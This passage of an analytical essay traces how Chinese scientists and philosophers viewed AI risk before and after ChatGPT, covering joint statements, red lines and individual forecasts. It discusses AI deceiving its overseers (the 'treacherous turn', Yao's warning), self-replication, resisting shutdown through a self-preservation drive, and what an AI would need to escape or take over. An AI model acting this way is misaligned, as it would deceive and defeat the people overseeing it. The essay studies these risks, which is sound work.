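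The Future of Life Institute newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* names Andrew Yao among the signatories, along with a company executive named Peng Zhang, presumably the head of Zhipu. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* adds Ya-Qin Zhang. There is no confirmation that Zeng Yi signed, though doing so would fit his record.

It is debatable how much policy the ban contains, since the signatories don't say who would enforce it or how anyone would measure consensus. The commentary *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* interprets its purpose as establishing publicly that people reject any action with a substantial chance of directly bringing about superintelligence under present conditions. Someone could accept that without having a particular law in mind.

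Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang signed again at the fifth dialogue, held in London on 17–19 April 2026, as Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports. This declaration focused on people misusing AI. The signatories warn in the full text, published in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) ("Preventing AI-driven attacks from causing widespread harm to society"), that within a year criminals, terrorists and lone individuals will have some cyberattack capabilities that only states used to have. Their second concern is biological attacks. They ask for testing before release, delays where the tests justify them, and limits on who can use the most dangerous models. The declaration mentions loss of control only near the end, as one of the broader risks ahead.

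The table covers the scholars and officials most relevant to the comparison. A dash means no confirmed signature, which does not imply that the person refused to sign.

| | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Ditchley | Beijing | Venice | Shanghai | Superintelligence ban | London |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng Yi | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes (press) | Yes |
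| Andrew Yao | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zhang Hongjiang | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Xue Lan | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Fu Ying | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Huang Tiejun | – | – | – | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Cai Hengjin | Probably | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | – |

### Why one signature doesn't imply another

A company that started training a model slightly more powerful than GPT-4 in June 2023 would have gone against the pause letter whatever safety measures it took, because the letter called for every developer to stop. If the company had registered the model, let auditors in, spent a third of its research budget on safety and passed every test, it would have done more or less what the Ditchley signatories asked for four months later. It would not have gone against the extinction statement, which doesn't rule out any particular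 act, and the ban on superintelligence would apply only if the company was building superintelligence.

A second company has a small, cheap model, weaker than GPT-4, that can copy itself onto other computers without help. The pause letter wouldn't cover this model, but building it would break the Beijing red lines. A third company is close to building a superintelligence and has convinced its national regulator that the system is safe. That might satisfy the Venice signatories, but the 2025 ban would still stop the project if most scientists weren't convinced it was safe or the public didn't want it.

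So a scientist can consistently support some of these demands and reject others. One who wants to ban superintelligence might oppose the pause because he thinks models slightly beyond GPT-4 are useful and fairly harmless. Another who considers superintelligence a fantasy might support the pause because he worries about fake news. The demands also differ in duration. The pause would run for a fixed minimum period, while the ban would last until its two conditions were met, which might never happen. Red lines have no end date, but developers could still do anything that doesn't cross them.

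None of the eight texts contains a probability. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could sign the extinction statement alongside someone who puts it at one in two, because even the lower figure would justify a great deal of effort. The texts also contain few dates. The Ditchley signatories mention "the coming decades", which could mean 2035 or 2080. The one-year forecast from London is about cyberattacks. In the note to the superintelligence statement, "the coming decade" is the companies' stated target, which a signatory may well expect them to miss.

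### Did any philosopher in China sign?

No philosopher at a mainland university appears on the extinction statement or on the lists from the first four dialogues. Zhao Tingyang, Yang Qingfeng and Wang Xingfu are all absent. Two philosophers at Hong Kong universities, Nathaniel Sharadin of the University of Hong Kong and Ahti-Veikko Pietarinen of Hong Kong Baptist University, had signed the extinction statement by 31 May 2023. Neither has visibly taken part in the Chinese-language debate about superintelligence.

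The absence of mainland Chinese philosophers from the dialogues means little, since the organisers were mainly looking for computer scientists and governance experts. Their absence from the Venice dialogue is slightly surprising, because the Berggruen Institute, where Bing Song works with Chinese philosophers, helped to host it. Their absence from the extinction statement is better evidence, because the Center for AI Safety wanted signatures from public figures as well as AI experts, and well-known Western philosophers such as David Chalmers, Daniel Dennett and Peter Singer signed. But the Center is American and its text was in English, so it may never have approached anyone in a Chinese philosophy department. The Future of Life Institute's two petitions each have tens of thousands of names, so a mainland philosopher could easily have signed one without any newspaper reporting it.

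## Did the scientists change their own estimates?

Huang Tiejun, Zhang Bo and Zeng Yi all discussed dangerous AI in their own words both before and after ChatGPT's release. Their remarks are better evidence of their earlier views than signatures on joint statements, which are poor evidence of what a scientist believed the year before. Searches found nothing comparable from before the release by Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zhou Bowen or Zheng Nanning, whose first known warnings all came later.

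### Huang Tiejun kept his date

In January 2015, Huang published an article about whether people could build a "superbrain", a machine that matches or surpasses the human brain. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, he saw no fundamental obstacle to building one by imitating the brain, either physically or in software. He thought a machine's components could be faster and smaller than neurons, and that machines could work without rest, cooperate in any number and improve themselves. He expected that by 2025 people would know whether machines could surpass them.

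He was mostly looking forward to it. He hoped that a superbrain would be less narrow-minded than people, and that humanity would overcome its physical limits and join the superbrain's more magnificent evolution. He admitted that he might be too optimistic and that nobody yet knew whether to expect angels or devils.

The 2021 paper on strong AI that Huang wrote with six colleagues is much more pessimistic. They warned that if AI began to improve itself explosively, the result would be catastrophic by default. They also discussed Bostrom's idea of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI obeys people while it is weak and stops once it is strong. They reasoned that if this can happen, a system's behavior in early tests doesn't show whether it will be reliable later. Jiang Xiaoyuan had made a similar point in 2015 about machines that fail the Turing test on purpose.

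As remedies, Huang and his colleagues proposed understanding AI systems better, aligning and controlling them, and standardising how engineers design and train them. Their paper is confused in places. It calls evolutionary algorithms a feasible way to give an AI human values, then says almost immediately that reproducing the evolution of those values would be extremely difficult and would require simulating a whole brain. The Logogram essay points out that the paper also uses "consciousness" both for a useful ability to learn and for a source of danger.

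The largest change in Huang's published view of the danger came before ChatGPT. In 2015 he considered the outcome an open question and leaned towards hope, but by 2021 he had co-authored a paper that described catastrophe as the default outcome. The paper had seven authors, so he may not have written that claim himself. Anyone who started following him in 2023 could easily have mistaken his warnings for a reaction to language models.

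His comments after ChatGPT were similar. He said that AI was frightening because it learns practically everything and runs thousands of times faster than people. In 2023 he pointed out that a large language model already had more general knowledge than any individual. He also distinguished sudden dangers, such as the first atomic bomb, from gradual ones, such as pollution from chemical fertilisers, and classed the flood of low-quality text from language models as gradual.

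Huang's forecast hardly changed. In 2015 he expected AGI around 2045. The 2021 paper suggested that within twenty years (by about 2041) scientists might study brains closely enough to design a computer on which AGI could run. In 2024 he said that within twenty years (by about 2044) AI would perceive the world as people do, be able to do anything they can, and be orders of magnitude faster.

It is a little surprising that Huang kept the same date, because his 2015 forecast assumed a machine with analogue hardware modelled on the brain, and ChatGPT came from a different line of research. If he saw language models as a second route to AGI, we might expect him to have brought the date forward. He may think that they won't make AGI arrive any sooner, or he may just prefer round numbers. Either way, AGI was thirty years off by his forecast in 2015 and twenty years off in 2024, so he could reasonably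 have become more worried without changing the date.

Huang's proposed remedies are harder to follow. The Logogram essay is the only source for his signature on the pause letter, which newspaper reports on the Chinese signatories did not mention. In a mid-2025 interview he credited the letter with delaying GPT-5. That is implausible, because OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime, including o1, its first reasoning model. Yet in the same interview he said that the right response to risk was to speed up defences, not to slow down capabilities. The Chinese word for "contradiction" combines "spear" and "shield", and when the interviewer asked whether the two aims were contradictory, Huang replied that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear because it is too sharp.

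Huang could reconcile these positions by saying that a six-month pause gives people building defences time to catch up with those building capabilities, before both sides resume work. But even a short pause slows capabilities, so he had at least changed his emphasis by 2025. He took both positions after ChatGPT's release. His 2025 position is close to that of the 2021 paper, which already listed defences and did not recommend stopping. His support for the pause looks like a temporary departure from a fairly stable view.

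He has also wanted people to invest as much in dealing with risks as in development, though he doubted that they would. His own academy has produced little research on AI safety. He remains hopeful about the distant future, and has described AGI as the guardian of human civilisation, saying that it would expand into space while people watched over the Earth. In 2015 he had hoped that people would go into space with it.

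### Zhang Bo's early alarm

Zhang Bo made his remark about losing control of rudimentary machines at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 10 November 2022, twenty days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Experts: Develop AI as safe, useful 'knife'* (Cui, 2022) reports a more tentative version, in which he said that people appeared to have started losing control sooner than expected. In both versions, Zhang was correcting an older belief that machines would become a threat only when they approached human intelligence.

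Zhang explains the problem through three generations of AI. First-generation programs followed rules written by experts, and they were rigid and could do little. Second-generation systems learn from data and are more capable, but they are hard to explain or control. They are also fragile. A slightly altered picture, for example, can fool them. Zhang wants a third generation that combines the knowledge of the first with the data of the second.

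Most of the dangers he described in 2022 were of this kind. He talked about biased algorithms, attacks on AI systems and deepfakes (convincing fake images or recordings), and he already considered deepfake fraud a serious problem. At the time, he dismissed the risk that people would use AI to make weapons.

But he also had a longer-term fear. Cui reports that Zhang wanted measures to stop people losing control of machines and of "potentially sentient robots", because otherwise science-fiction scenarios might come true. He has also said that AI with "subjective consciousness" would have catastrophic consequences, and that people would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves, so they should restrict and regulate them. The Logogram essay doesn't date these two remarks, but even if he made both after ChatGPT, they repeat a fear he had already expressed in Wuzhen.

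Zhang's proposed remedies also barely changed. In 2022 he wanted developers to assess systems rigorously and supervise them throughout research, development and use, and he wanted legal penalties and public pressure to deter deliberate misuse. In 2023 he recommended thorough evaluations and predictions during design. He has also repeatedly called for international cooperation and for standards that serve the interests of all humanity.

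Zhang thinks a machine can't become intelligent if it must obey people completely, so people have to give it some freedom and initiative. If he is right, loss of control results partly from people's choice to build more capable machines, and better engineering can reduce it but never remove it. One might object that a good doctor has plenty of initiative and still stops treatment when the patient refuses it. An AI can likewise be free to decide how to do a task while obeying people about whether to do it, and control over a very capable AI depends mostly on that obedience.

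Zhang has also speculated that fully aligning a language model with humans would require giving it self-awareness. He thought this unnecessary, because machine intelligence needn't resemble human intelligence. He also has reason to avoid it, because self-awareness is very close to consciousness, and he thinks conscious machines would be catastrophic.

His post as chief scientist of RealAI, which sells protection for AI systems, might explain some of this emphasis. The company grew out of the Tsinghua institute that Zhang heads. According to *Wenhui Bao*, it detects AI-generated content and looks for weaknesses in models, and in April 2023 it made an image model from Meta fail by adding a few doctored examples. A company like that benefits when customers worry about deepfakes and fragile software. It gains much less from a fear of conscious machines, because it has no product to stop them.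 Zhang Weiqiang, who runs the company's research institute on AI governance, told the newspaper that a chatbot talks nonsense because of a technical defect, not because it is self-conscious.

There is no sign that ChatGPT changed Zhang Bo's views. It might have strengthened them, because it was a popular product with the same faults he had described.

### Zeng Yi, from long-term research to slowing down

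Zeng Yi had been concerned about superintelligence for several years before ChatGPT. He was the lead drafter of the principles in the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), one of which encourages continuous research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the Future of Life Institute asked him what the disease could teach people about other catastrophes. He replied, in the institute's *Yi Zeng*, that nobody knew when AGI and superintelligence would come, but that any way of building them could lead to catastrophe. He wanted long-term research and a well-coordinated global team.

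Much of his other work was about that coordination. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Yi Zeng* lists a 2020 paper on overcoming barriers to cooperation between cultures in AI ethics. In February 2021, Zeng (2021) argued that the world needed lasting cooperation on AI even more than on understanding the brain. His laboratory was also designing a brain-inspired network as a step towards AGI, so he hoped to help build the technology he was warning about.

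Zeng's slides for a talk in November 2020 show that he expected machines to become more human and humans to become more like machines, until both turned into superintelligent "conscious living becomings" (Zeng, 2020). He asked who "we" would be at that point, and he wanted a society in which humans and AI live in symbiosis. Like Zhao Tingyang, he imagined superintelligence as conscious, but he was more hopeful about living with it.

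After ChatGPT, he became more specific about the danger and much more insistent about acting soon. He told *Wenhui Bao* in May 2023 that AI's threats were as important as climate change and perhaps more urgent. He supported the pause because generative models could turn a potential risk into a real one within weeks, and companies were saying little about how to prevent this. Because he was explicitly reacting to generative AI, the interview is unusually good evidence of its influence.

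ChatGPT made Zeng more anxious about what people would do with AI, but the risks he had in mind were mostly short-term. He worried that fake information would destroy trust, and that institutions would hand decisions to tools that can't take responsibility for them. He did not think ChatGPT was close to superintelligence. He said a language model has no concept of "I", so it can't tell itself from others, put itself in someone else's place or feel empathy. If a user types that he is unhappy, the model may respond with a question about how to cheer him up, but only because it has learned which texts go together.

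He told the United Nations Security Council on 18 July 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the short term and the long term (International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, *AI for the good of international peace and security*, 2023). The short-term claim is more surprising, because he said in the same speech that existing AI was not truly intelligent. He argued that AI can exploit human weaknesses and that people have not found a way to protect themselves, but he didn't explain how this could kill everyone. One possibility is that a government trusts a misleading system during a nuclear crisis, which would fit his demand in the speech that humans always make the final decision about nuclear weapons.

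In the long term, he said, people have given superintelligence no practical reason to protect them, and finding one may take decades. He suggested that people might have to change how they treat each other, other species and the environment. He made this idea a little clearer in March 2024, when he said that a superintelligence would see humans as humans see ants. The remark appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of quotations compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that opposes building superintelligence. People are careless with ants, so a superintelligence that learned from their example would be careless with people. But better human behaviour would be an uncertain safeguard, because a superintelligence might not follow people's example, even if it had read everything ever written about kindness to animals.

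On 9 January 2026, *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, published an interview in which Zeng discussed superintelligence with one of its commentators. China Daily published English excerpts the next month in *Superintelligence development* (2026). Zeng described superintelligence as a life-like entity with its own consciousness, much as he had in his 2020 slides. He said people hope it will be "super-altruistic", but it might turn out "super-malevolent", and its abilities could magnify even a small difference between its goals and human values into a catastrophe.

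Zeng also thought that the usual method of alignment would probably not work on a superintelligence. OpenAI had used this method on ChatGPT, training it partly on people's rankings of its answers. He thought a superintelligence should instead develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism by itself. This is hard to reconcile with what he had said about chatbots in 2023. If a machine needs a self before it can feel empathy, making AI moral means giving it a self, and he thinks a mind of its own is part of what would make superintelligence hard to control. Zeng may consider this unavoidable, since he assumes that superintelligence will be conscious anyway. The risk would still be a good reason not to give a machine a self until someone knows how to make it moral.

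He ended the interview with a plea to slow down a little and lay a foundation for safety, because rushing for quick success might put humanity in irreversible danger. At a panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders that April, he said there was no scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe enough to rule out catastrophe, and no practical way to do it.

Of the seven scientists, Zeng revised his view most clearly, but only in part. He already believed in 2020 that superintelligence was possible and might be catastrophic. He gave no date for it then and has given none since. His advice did change. In 2020 he wanted research on the way to superintelligence, and since 2023 he has also wanted developers to slow down, first for six months and then for as long as safety requires. He also now treats the threat as more urgent and names extinction, which he had not done earlier in any of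 these texts.

Zeng's job probably does not explain the difference. He now heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which gives him a professional interest in warnings about AI, but in 2020 he already directed a research centre for AI ethics and safety. Political conditions are a more serious complication. In the interview he praised China's Global AI Governance Initiative, so by 2026 some of what he said was also official policy. But he had signed the pause letter about seven months before that initiative appeared. China already had national principles for AI governance, which he had helped to draft, but as he described them in 2021, they stressed harmony, inclusion and openness. The letter's demand that companies stop training went well beyond that.

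### Four scientists who spoke later

Ya-Qin Zhang was the first of the remaining four to speak, when he signed the extinction statement in May 2023. That year he also compared AI to nuclear technology, and said that if humanity had a choice, it might be best never to discover dangerous materials such as uranium and radium. The comparison is gloomier than the statement he signed, because it implies that people might have been better off without AI. Like Jiang Xiaoyuan in 2017, Zhang seemed to think that the choice no longer existed, and he has since worked on international agreements to manage the danger.

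As a former president of Baidu, he was well known in the industry and must have spoken about AI many times before 2023, but searches found no earlier comment by him on loss of control. He may have thought the danger small, or he may have thought about it privately and seen no reason to mention it. Without an earlier comment for comparison, his warning counts as a first statement and doesn't show whether he changed his estimate.

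The same is true of Andrew Yao. His earliest known statement is the one he signed at Ditchley in October 2023. Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science. Singer and colleagues describe him as one of the main figures behind the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of Chinese institutions that presents itself as the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that he gave a keynote speech when the network introduced itself in Paris in February 2025.

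In June 2025 Yao warned that large models would deceive people once the models became intelligent enough, and called for attention to existential risks, meaning dangers to humanity's survival. This goes further than the Ditchley statement, in which he and his co-signatories wrote only that AI may pose such a risk in the coming decades. Yao was now saying that deception, one way people might lose control, would happen.

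MIRI's collection includes the warning but not his reasons. One common argument is that misleading the people who might correct it could help a capable AI achieve almost any goal. That would explain why deception becomes more likely as models improve, but not why it is certain. A model whose goals included being corrected by people would have no such reason to mislead them.

Yao's public concern became more concrete between 2023 and 2025, but this may not reflect a change of mind. In March 2024 he had already signed the Beijing red lines, which would forbid anyone to develop AI that deceives its creators, so he evidently took deception seriously more than a year before his own warning. A month after that warning, he signed the Shanghai statement, according to which some systems already tended to undermine their creators' control. The warning and the statement are compatible if existing models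 deceive people occasionally and clumsily, while cleverer ones will do it well. His view before ChatGPT remains unknown.

Zhou Bowen says he has been thinking about AGI since 2016. His recollection is weaker evidence than a text from that year would be, because people often remember their past views as closer to their present ones than they were. He could also have been thinking about AGI without worrying about it. He spent more than a decade at IBM in the United States and later led AI work at the online retailer JD.com, and his public engagement with safety came after both jobs.

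The earliest dated statement is Zhou's "AI-45° Law", which he presented at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024. He wants safety to advance as fast as capability, so that a graph of one against the other is a straight line at 45 degrees. The Logogram essay suggests that he may have taken the idea from a similar graph published shortly before by METR, an American group that tests AI systems.

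The law is a memorable complaint that safety has fallen behind, but it isn't a measurement. The angle of a line on a graph depends on the units on each axis, and nobody has a common unit for safety and capability. The law also wouldn't show how much safety is enough, since a company could double both its safety tests and its model's ability to attack computer networks and still leave the public worse off.

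In 2025 Zhou began to distinguish "making AI safe" from "making safe AI". By "making safe AI" he meant building safety into a system from the start. He proposed five levels of AGI, with a safety standard for each. At the fourth level, "Architect", AI would outperform 99 per cent of human experts in many fields, and he wanted such a system to be able to reflect on itself to stay safe. This suggests that he takes the possibility of such AI seriously, though he gave no date for it.

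Zhou's laboratory has done more about the problem than most. According to Concordia AI, which co-wrote the laboratory's framework for managing severe risks, the framework covers dangers including deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research. Researchers tested 18 large models against its warning signs. But SafeWork-R1, the laboratory's supposedly safe-by-design model, seems to have been trained in much the same way as other advanced models. Zhou's approach to safety has developed since 2024, but there is no earlier position for him to have changed.

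Zheng Nanning, an academician and former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, was the last to take up the subject. In April 2025 he briefed the Politburo, the two dozen most senior officials of the Communist Party, about AI. That July he gave a keynote at the World AI Conference that included one slide on safety and governance. He said that AI was showing an ability to improve itself, and that once it took over its own training, it would develop faster and might go beyond what people could predict or control.

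The 2016 article in *Science & Technology Review* that announced the singularity made a similar argument, citing AlphaGo as evidence. Zheng was more careful, because he made the danger depend on a specific step that AI had not yet completed. He also warned that companies and countries that rush to deploy AI may gain a temporary strategic advantage but weaken human oversight. Jiang had accepted such a race as unavoidable, but Zheng questioned whether winning it would be worth much.

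Concordia AI reports that Zheng had not previously spoken publicly about the safety of the most advanced AI. His statement came more than two and a half years after ChatGPT. By then there were models that reasoned at length before answering and agents that carried out tasks by themselves, which are more obvious reasons to worry about AI that improves itself than the original chatbot was. The delay makes ChatGPT an unlikely immediate cause of his concern, though it may have started the work that eventually alarmed him.

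### The autumn of 2026

Searches found no new statement by any of the seven from autumn 2026. The closest to one is from Zhang Hongjiang, who signed the first three dialogue statements and is now a partner at a venture capital firm. In Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says*, from late September, he said that people should put more effort into testing whether models are reliable and secure than into expanding what they can do. His view is closer to Zeng's wish to slow down than to Huang's preference for developing safeguards while capabilities advance.

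That November, *Qiushi*, the Party's journal of theory, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI that threatens human survival and has goals that conflict with human expectations (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). Huang and his colleagues had written about the same danger in 2021, when it was an unusual subject for Chinese scientists. A scientist who raises it now can cite a Party journal, so future warnings will be weaker evidence of personal conviction than those from 2021 or 2023.

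In the table, "before" and "after" refer to ChatGPT's release.

| Person | Before | After | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang Tiejun | Hopeful in 2015; catastrophe the default in 2021; AGI around 2045 | AGI around 2044; supported a pause, then preferred stronger defences | Repeated view on danger and timing; temporary shift on remedy |
| Zhang Bo | People already losing control of crude machines; sentient robots a further danger | Conscious or smarter machines would be catastrophic or uncontrollable; evaluate and restrict them | Repeated view |
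| Zeng Yi | Superintelligence possibly catastrophic, date unknown; long-term research needed | Extinction risk; no known way to make superintelligence safe; slow down | Revision on remedy and urgency; repeated view on possibility; no date in either period |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | No statement found | Extinction risk a global priority; AI comparable to nuclear technology (2023) | First statement |
| Andrew Yao | No statement found | Possible existential risk (2023); intelligent models will deceive people (2025) | First statement, later more specific |
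| Zhou Bowen | Recalls thinking about AGI since 2016; no text found | Safety must keep pace with capability (2024); build it in from the start (2025) | First statement |
| Zheng Nanning | No statement found | AI that trains itself may escape human prediction and control (2025) | First statement |

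## Why did some philosophers still see only a tool?

Xu Yingjin, a professor in Fudan's School of Philosophy, thought ChatGPT was an overrated tool. He was better prepared than most philosophers to judge it, since he specialises in the philosophy of AI, published fifteen lectures on the subject in 2021, and was testing the chatbot himself by February 2023. In four papers between 2023 and 2025, he warned about what ChatGPT would do to its users, but never warned that it or its successors might escape human control.

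### Xu's position in August 2022

Three months before ChatGPT came out, Xu (2022) published *阐释的偏差* ("Deviations of interpretation"), an article on how films mislead people about AI. One of his examples was the Red Queen, a computer in the *Resident Evil* films that predicts what people will do and kills them to protect the company that owns it. Xu argued that computing power isn't knowledge. A computer can work out a missile's path only after scientists have given it a theory of aerodynamics, and on many moral questions people have no agreed theory to give it. He concluded that AI is human wisdom in another form and can't exceed the present limits of that wisdom.

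This claim is too strong. AlphaGo, which Xu discussed in the same article, is a counterexample, because it improved by playing against itself and then beat the best human players, exceeding the human limit at Go. Xu answered that Go has exact rules for deciding who wins, and that the program couldn't transfer its skill to anything else. Both points were true, but they only show that AI had surpassed people in a narrow field.

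He also thought campaigners against "killer robots" were exaggerating. Commanders would still choose where an automatic weapon flew and what it could attack, so it would be part of a human army rather than a third side in the war. He thought a system like the Red Queen was too far beyond existing technology to worry about yet, and he found it hard to imagine any organisation wanting to build a firing system wholly outside human control. But people can lose control of a system unintentionally, and Zhang Bo said that November that this had already begun.

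Xu also wrote in the article that chatbots could handle only the topics their makers had prepared, so a user couldn't expect one built to talk about the weather to discuss philosophy. ChatGPT would soon discuss philosophy with anyone who asked, and this was probably the feature most likely to change his mind.

### A machine for repeating what everyone says

Xu (2023) argued in *“常人”“自欺”与聊天软件* ("'The They', self-deception and chat software") that ChatGPT merely combined the chatbot, an idea from the 1960s, with deep learning. He saw no real scientific innovation in it, only an enormous investment in data.

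Xu's worry came from the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Jean-Paul Sartre. Heidegger wrote about *das Man*, "the They", the anonymous public whose opinions people pick up without asking whether they believe them. Sartre described a kind of self-deception in which people hide their own freedom from themselves, such as a café waiter who behaves as if he could never be anything else, though he half knows better. Xu thought that ChatGPT would strengthen *das Man* and so encourage this self-deception.

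Xu gave four reasons. OpenAI's contractor paid some of the people who rated the chatbot's answers less than two dollars an hour, so they had time only for conventional judgements. The company's political values also shaped the answers. The training data came from the past, and in his tests the chatbot couldn't deal with events after 2021. Finally, it adjusted to each user, which Xu considered flattery. He added that an organised crowd could exploit this to change its answers, as a weapon in "cognitive warfare". If ChatGPT had existed in Ptolemy's time, he wrote, it might have kept marking Copernicus wrong for ever.

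The fourth reason fits badly with the others. If ChatGPT repeats majority opinion, its users' views should become more alike, but if it gives each user the answers he wants, their views should diverge. Xu predicted in another paper that spring that it would trap people in separate bubbles and widen their disagreements. Both could happen if users get the common opinions of their own group, but Xu doesn't say so, and he offers no evidence about how users' opinions changed.

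Xu did test ChatGPT's writing. On 17 February 2023 he asked it for the last conversation between Brutus and Caesar. Its first Brutus was a helpless man who hoped that Caesar's soul would find peace in heaven, an unlikely wish for a Roman in 44 BC. Xu then told it that Brutus was killing Caesar partly for the republic and partly because they loved the same woman. ChatGPT had Brutus announce that his love went beyond country and politics. Xu objected that a real politician would have hidden this motive, perhaps even from himself. In the version Xu wrote to show how it should be done, Brutus loudly denies that the woman matters and changes the subject to Cleopatra, but his anger shows that she does matter.

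He derived a new Turing test from this. A program would have the intelligence of a human writer if and only if its dialogue could show characters struggling with their own self-deception. ChatGPT failed, and he expected its successors to fail too.

In Xu's account, all the harm comes about through people. The chatbot has no self, so it can't deceive itself, want anything or take over. Xu called it a Leviathan without a personality, fed by capital and technology until it was huge. Xu expected heavy users to lose their ear for language and their insight into other people, and thought the future might be an age of grammatically correct mediocrity.

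### What a body is for

Xu's other paper that spring, *人工智能可能具有想象力吗?* ("Could AI have imagination?"), discussed future AI as well as ChatGPT. He took his idea of imagination from Miki Kiyoshi, a Japanese philosopher influenced by Marx who died in 1945. Miki thought imagination needs a body that senses and forms images. He thought it also involves will and emotion, develops through practical contact with the world, and binds a society together, as shared myths do.

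ChatGPT failed on all four counts. Xu compared it with Mary, the scientist in a thought experiment who has learned everything about colour in a black-and-white room. ChatGPT could likewise explain that cars stop at a red light, though it had never seen red. Xu argued that adding cameras wouldn't be enough, because the system would still need something to connect sensations with concepts.

Xu expected future AI to do better, but never to have human imagination fully. A robot can follow a recipe, he argued, but without a sense of taste it can't imagine a new dish, cook it and find out whether it is any good. It doesn't reproduce, so it would struggle to understand love, and it doesn't age or die as people do, so it would have little feeling for human myths about death. Xu concluded that AI could only assist people, and he finished by asking what would be unreasonable about always defining it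 as a tool of production, however advanced it became.

Yet Xu conceded that designers could give a robot a need to preserve itself, and that under threat it might then have a kind of emotion that concentrated all its thinking on the danger. Such a robot would have a reason to resist being switched off, even if it couldn't appreciate food or understand love. He also wrote that digital copying could make an AI's memory immortal, and concluded that it wouldn't share the human fear of death. But copying would also make the AI harder to shut down, because someone would have to find every copy. Xu discussed neither consequence. He could sensibly answer that designers should leave out the need for self-preservation, but an AI with almost any other goal may still have a reason to keep running.

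### A research assistant that makes things up

By the second half of 2023, Xu viewed the technology more favorably. In *缺乏知识图谱构建能力的ChatGPT* ("ChatGPT lacks the ability to build knowledge graphs"), he described some of its abilities as surprising and recommended it to scientists who knew their subject well. A knowledge graph is a map of how the facts in a field fit together. Xu compared ChatGPT to a tribal chief who has watched a visitor assemble a motorcycle thousands of times. The chief can repeat the steps, but he doesn't know what the parts do, so he can't safely change the order.

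The dangers Xu named here were to scholarship. ChatGPT had invented titles for books by the Japanese philosopher Nishida Kitarō, and an American court had fined lawyers who relied on cases it had made up. It also had trouble ignoring irrelevant facts. When a colleague told it that a company had earned 3 million this year and lost 5 million last year, then asked for this year's earnings, ChatGPT answered once with a loss of 2 million and once with a profit of 8 million. But the same colleague, a computational biologist, had found its advice on extending the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 much like that of human scientists. Xu concluded that experts could use ChatGPT for ideas if they checked everything, but shouldn't expect real scientific innovation from it.

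This changed Xu's estimate of how useful ChatGPT was, but not of how dangerous it was. In the same paper he urged China to try another route to AGI, through systems that reason from small amounts of data. He cited a speech recogniser of this kind that reached 64 per cent accuracy from 105 training examples, while a conventional one needed 84,843 to reach 93 per cent. So Xu isn't sceptical of AGI in general. If his preferred route succeeded, the resulting system would lack many of the faults that made ChatGPT seem harmless. His arguments about language models would be no reason to think it safe, and only his argument about bodies would still apply.

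### An old mistake about the mind

Two years later, Xu made the same objection to language models on broader philosophical grounds. In *Reflections on the Empiricist Assumption of Large Language Models* (2025), he traced their faults to David Hume's eighteenth-century theory of the mind. Hume thought the mind starts with simple impressions and learns by habit which ones go together. Engineers similarly cut text into small pieces called tokens and use statistics to place related ones near each other. Xu called language models Hume's ghost in digital clothing, and pointed out that Kant and many later philosophers had already rejected Hume's picture.

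He thought this explained why the models make things up, need so much data, and reason badly about what would happen if the facts were different. He contrasted them with the slave boy in Plato's *Meno*, who works out some geometry after a short conversation with Socrates. He also criticized "scaling laws", the formulas that predict how much a model improves as its makers add data and computing power. One group of researchers had found that increasing the model's size contributed about three times as much as increasing the data, while another had found the two about equal. He wrote that no mature science would accept such a loose law. He expected the technology to run short of data and the field to discover that it had put its faith in the wrong thing.

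But a theory that is wrong about people can still be useful for building a machine. Some contrary evidence appeared in the same journal issue as Xu's paper. According to the editor's introduction, a companion article found that language models did better than critics had predicted on tasks about causes and counterfactuals, although nobody had built a model of causation into them.

Xu also doubted that language models were a proper technology. He argued that people who use a technology should know why they have chosen those means, and that the developers knew neither the laws by which their models worked nor exactly whom they were serving. Wang Xingfu had found the same ignorance frightening, but Xu treated it as a sign of poor workmanship. He did not discuss a takeover or loss of control, and he again left open the possibility of AGI by some other route. He thus still rejected the danger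 from superintelligence. His new worries about conformity, self-deception and invented sources concerned ChatGPT as a product.

### Does a machine have to understand in order to escape?

Readers who find Xu's calm persuasive are probably assuming that a machine without understanding can't escape control, though he never says so explicitly. This assumption depends on the premise that only something that understands can get out of control, which is false as stated. A virus understands nothing and can still spread faster than doctors can contain it. A computer worm is just a program that copies itself, and administrators have sometimes taken days to remove one.

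A takeover would require more of an AI than an outbreak would. To defeat people who are trying to stop it, an AI would have to predict what they will do and plan for unprecedented situations. If that is what "understanding" means, the premise is plausible, and Xu's experiments support it rather well. A program that doesn't realise Brutus would hide a shameful motive is unlikely to be good at hiding anything itself. But a program that passed Xu's test would be worrying, because it would have shown that it knows how people conceal their reasons. That is most of what it would need to know to conceal its own intentions, if it had any.

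Xu's argument depends on which kind of understanding he means. If he means the kind that comes from having a body, growing old and tasting food, AI may never have it but could still outwit people. If he means the ability to predict and plan, AI's lack of it would keep people safe, but only until engineers supplied it. Xu's reasons for thinking that AI will never understand mostly concern the body, but to show that AI is harmless, he needs reasons that concern planning.

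### Which claims have gone out of date

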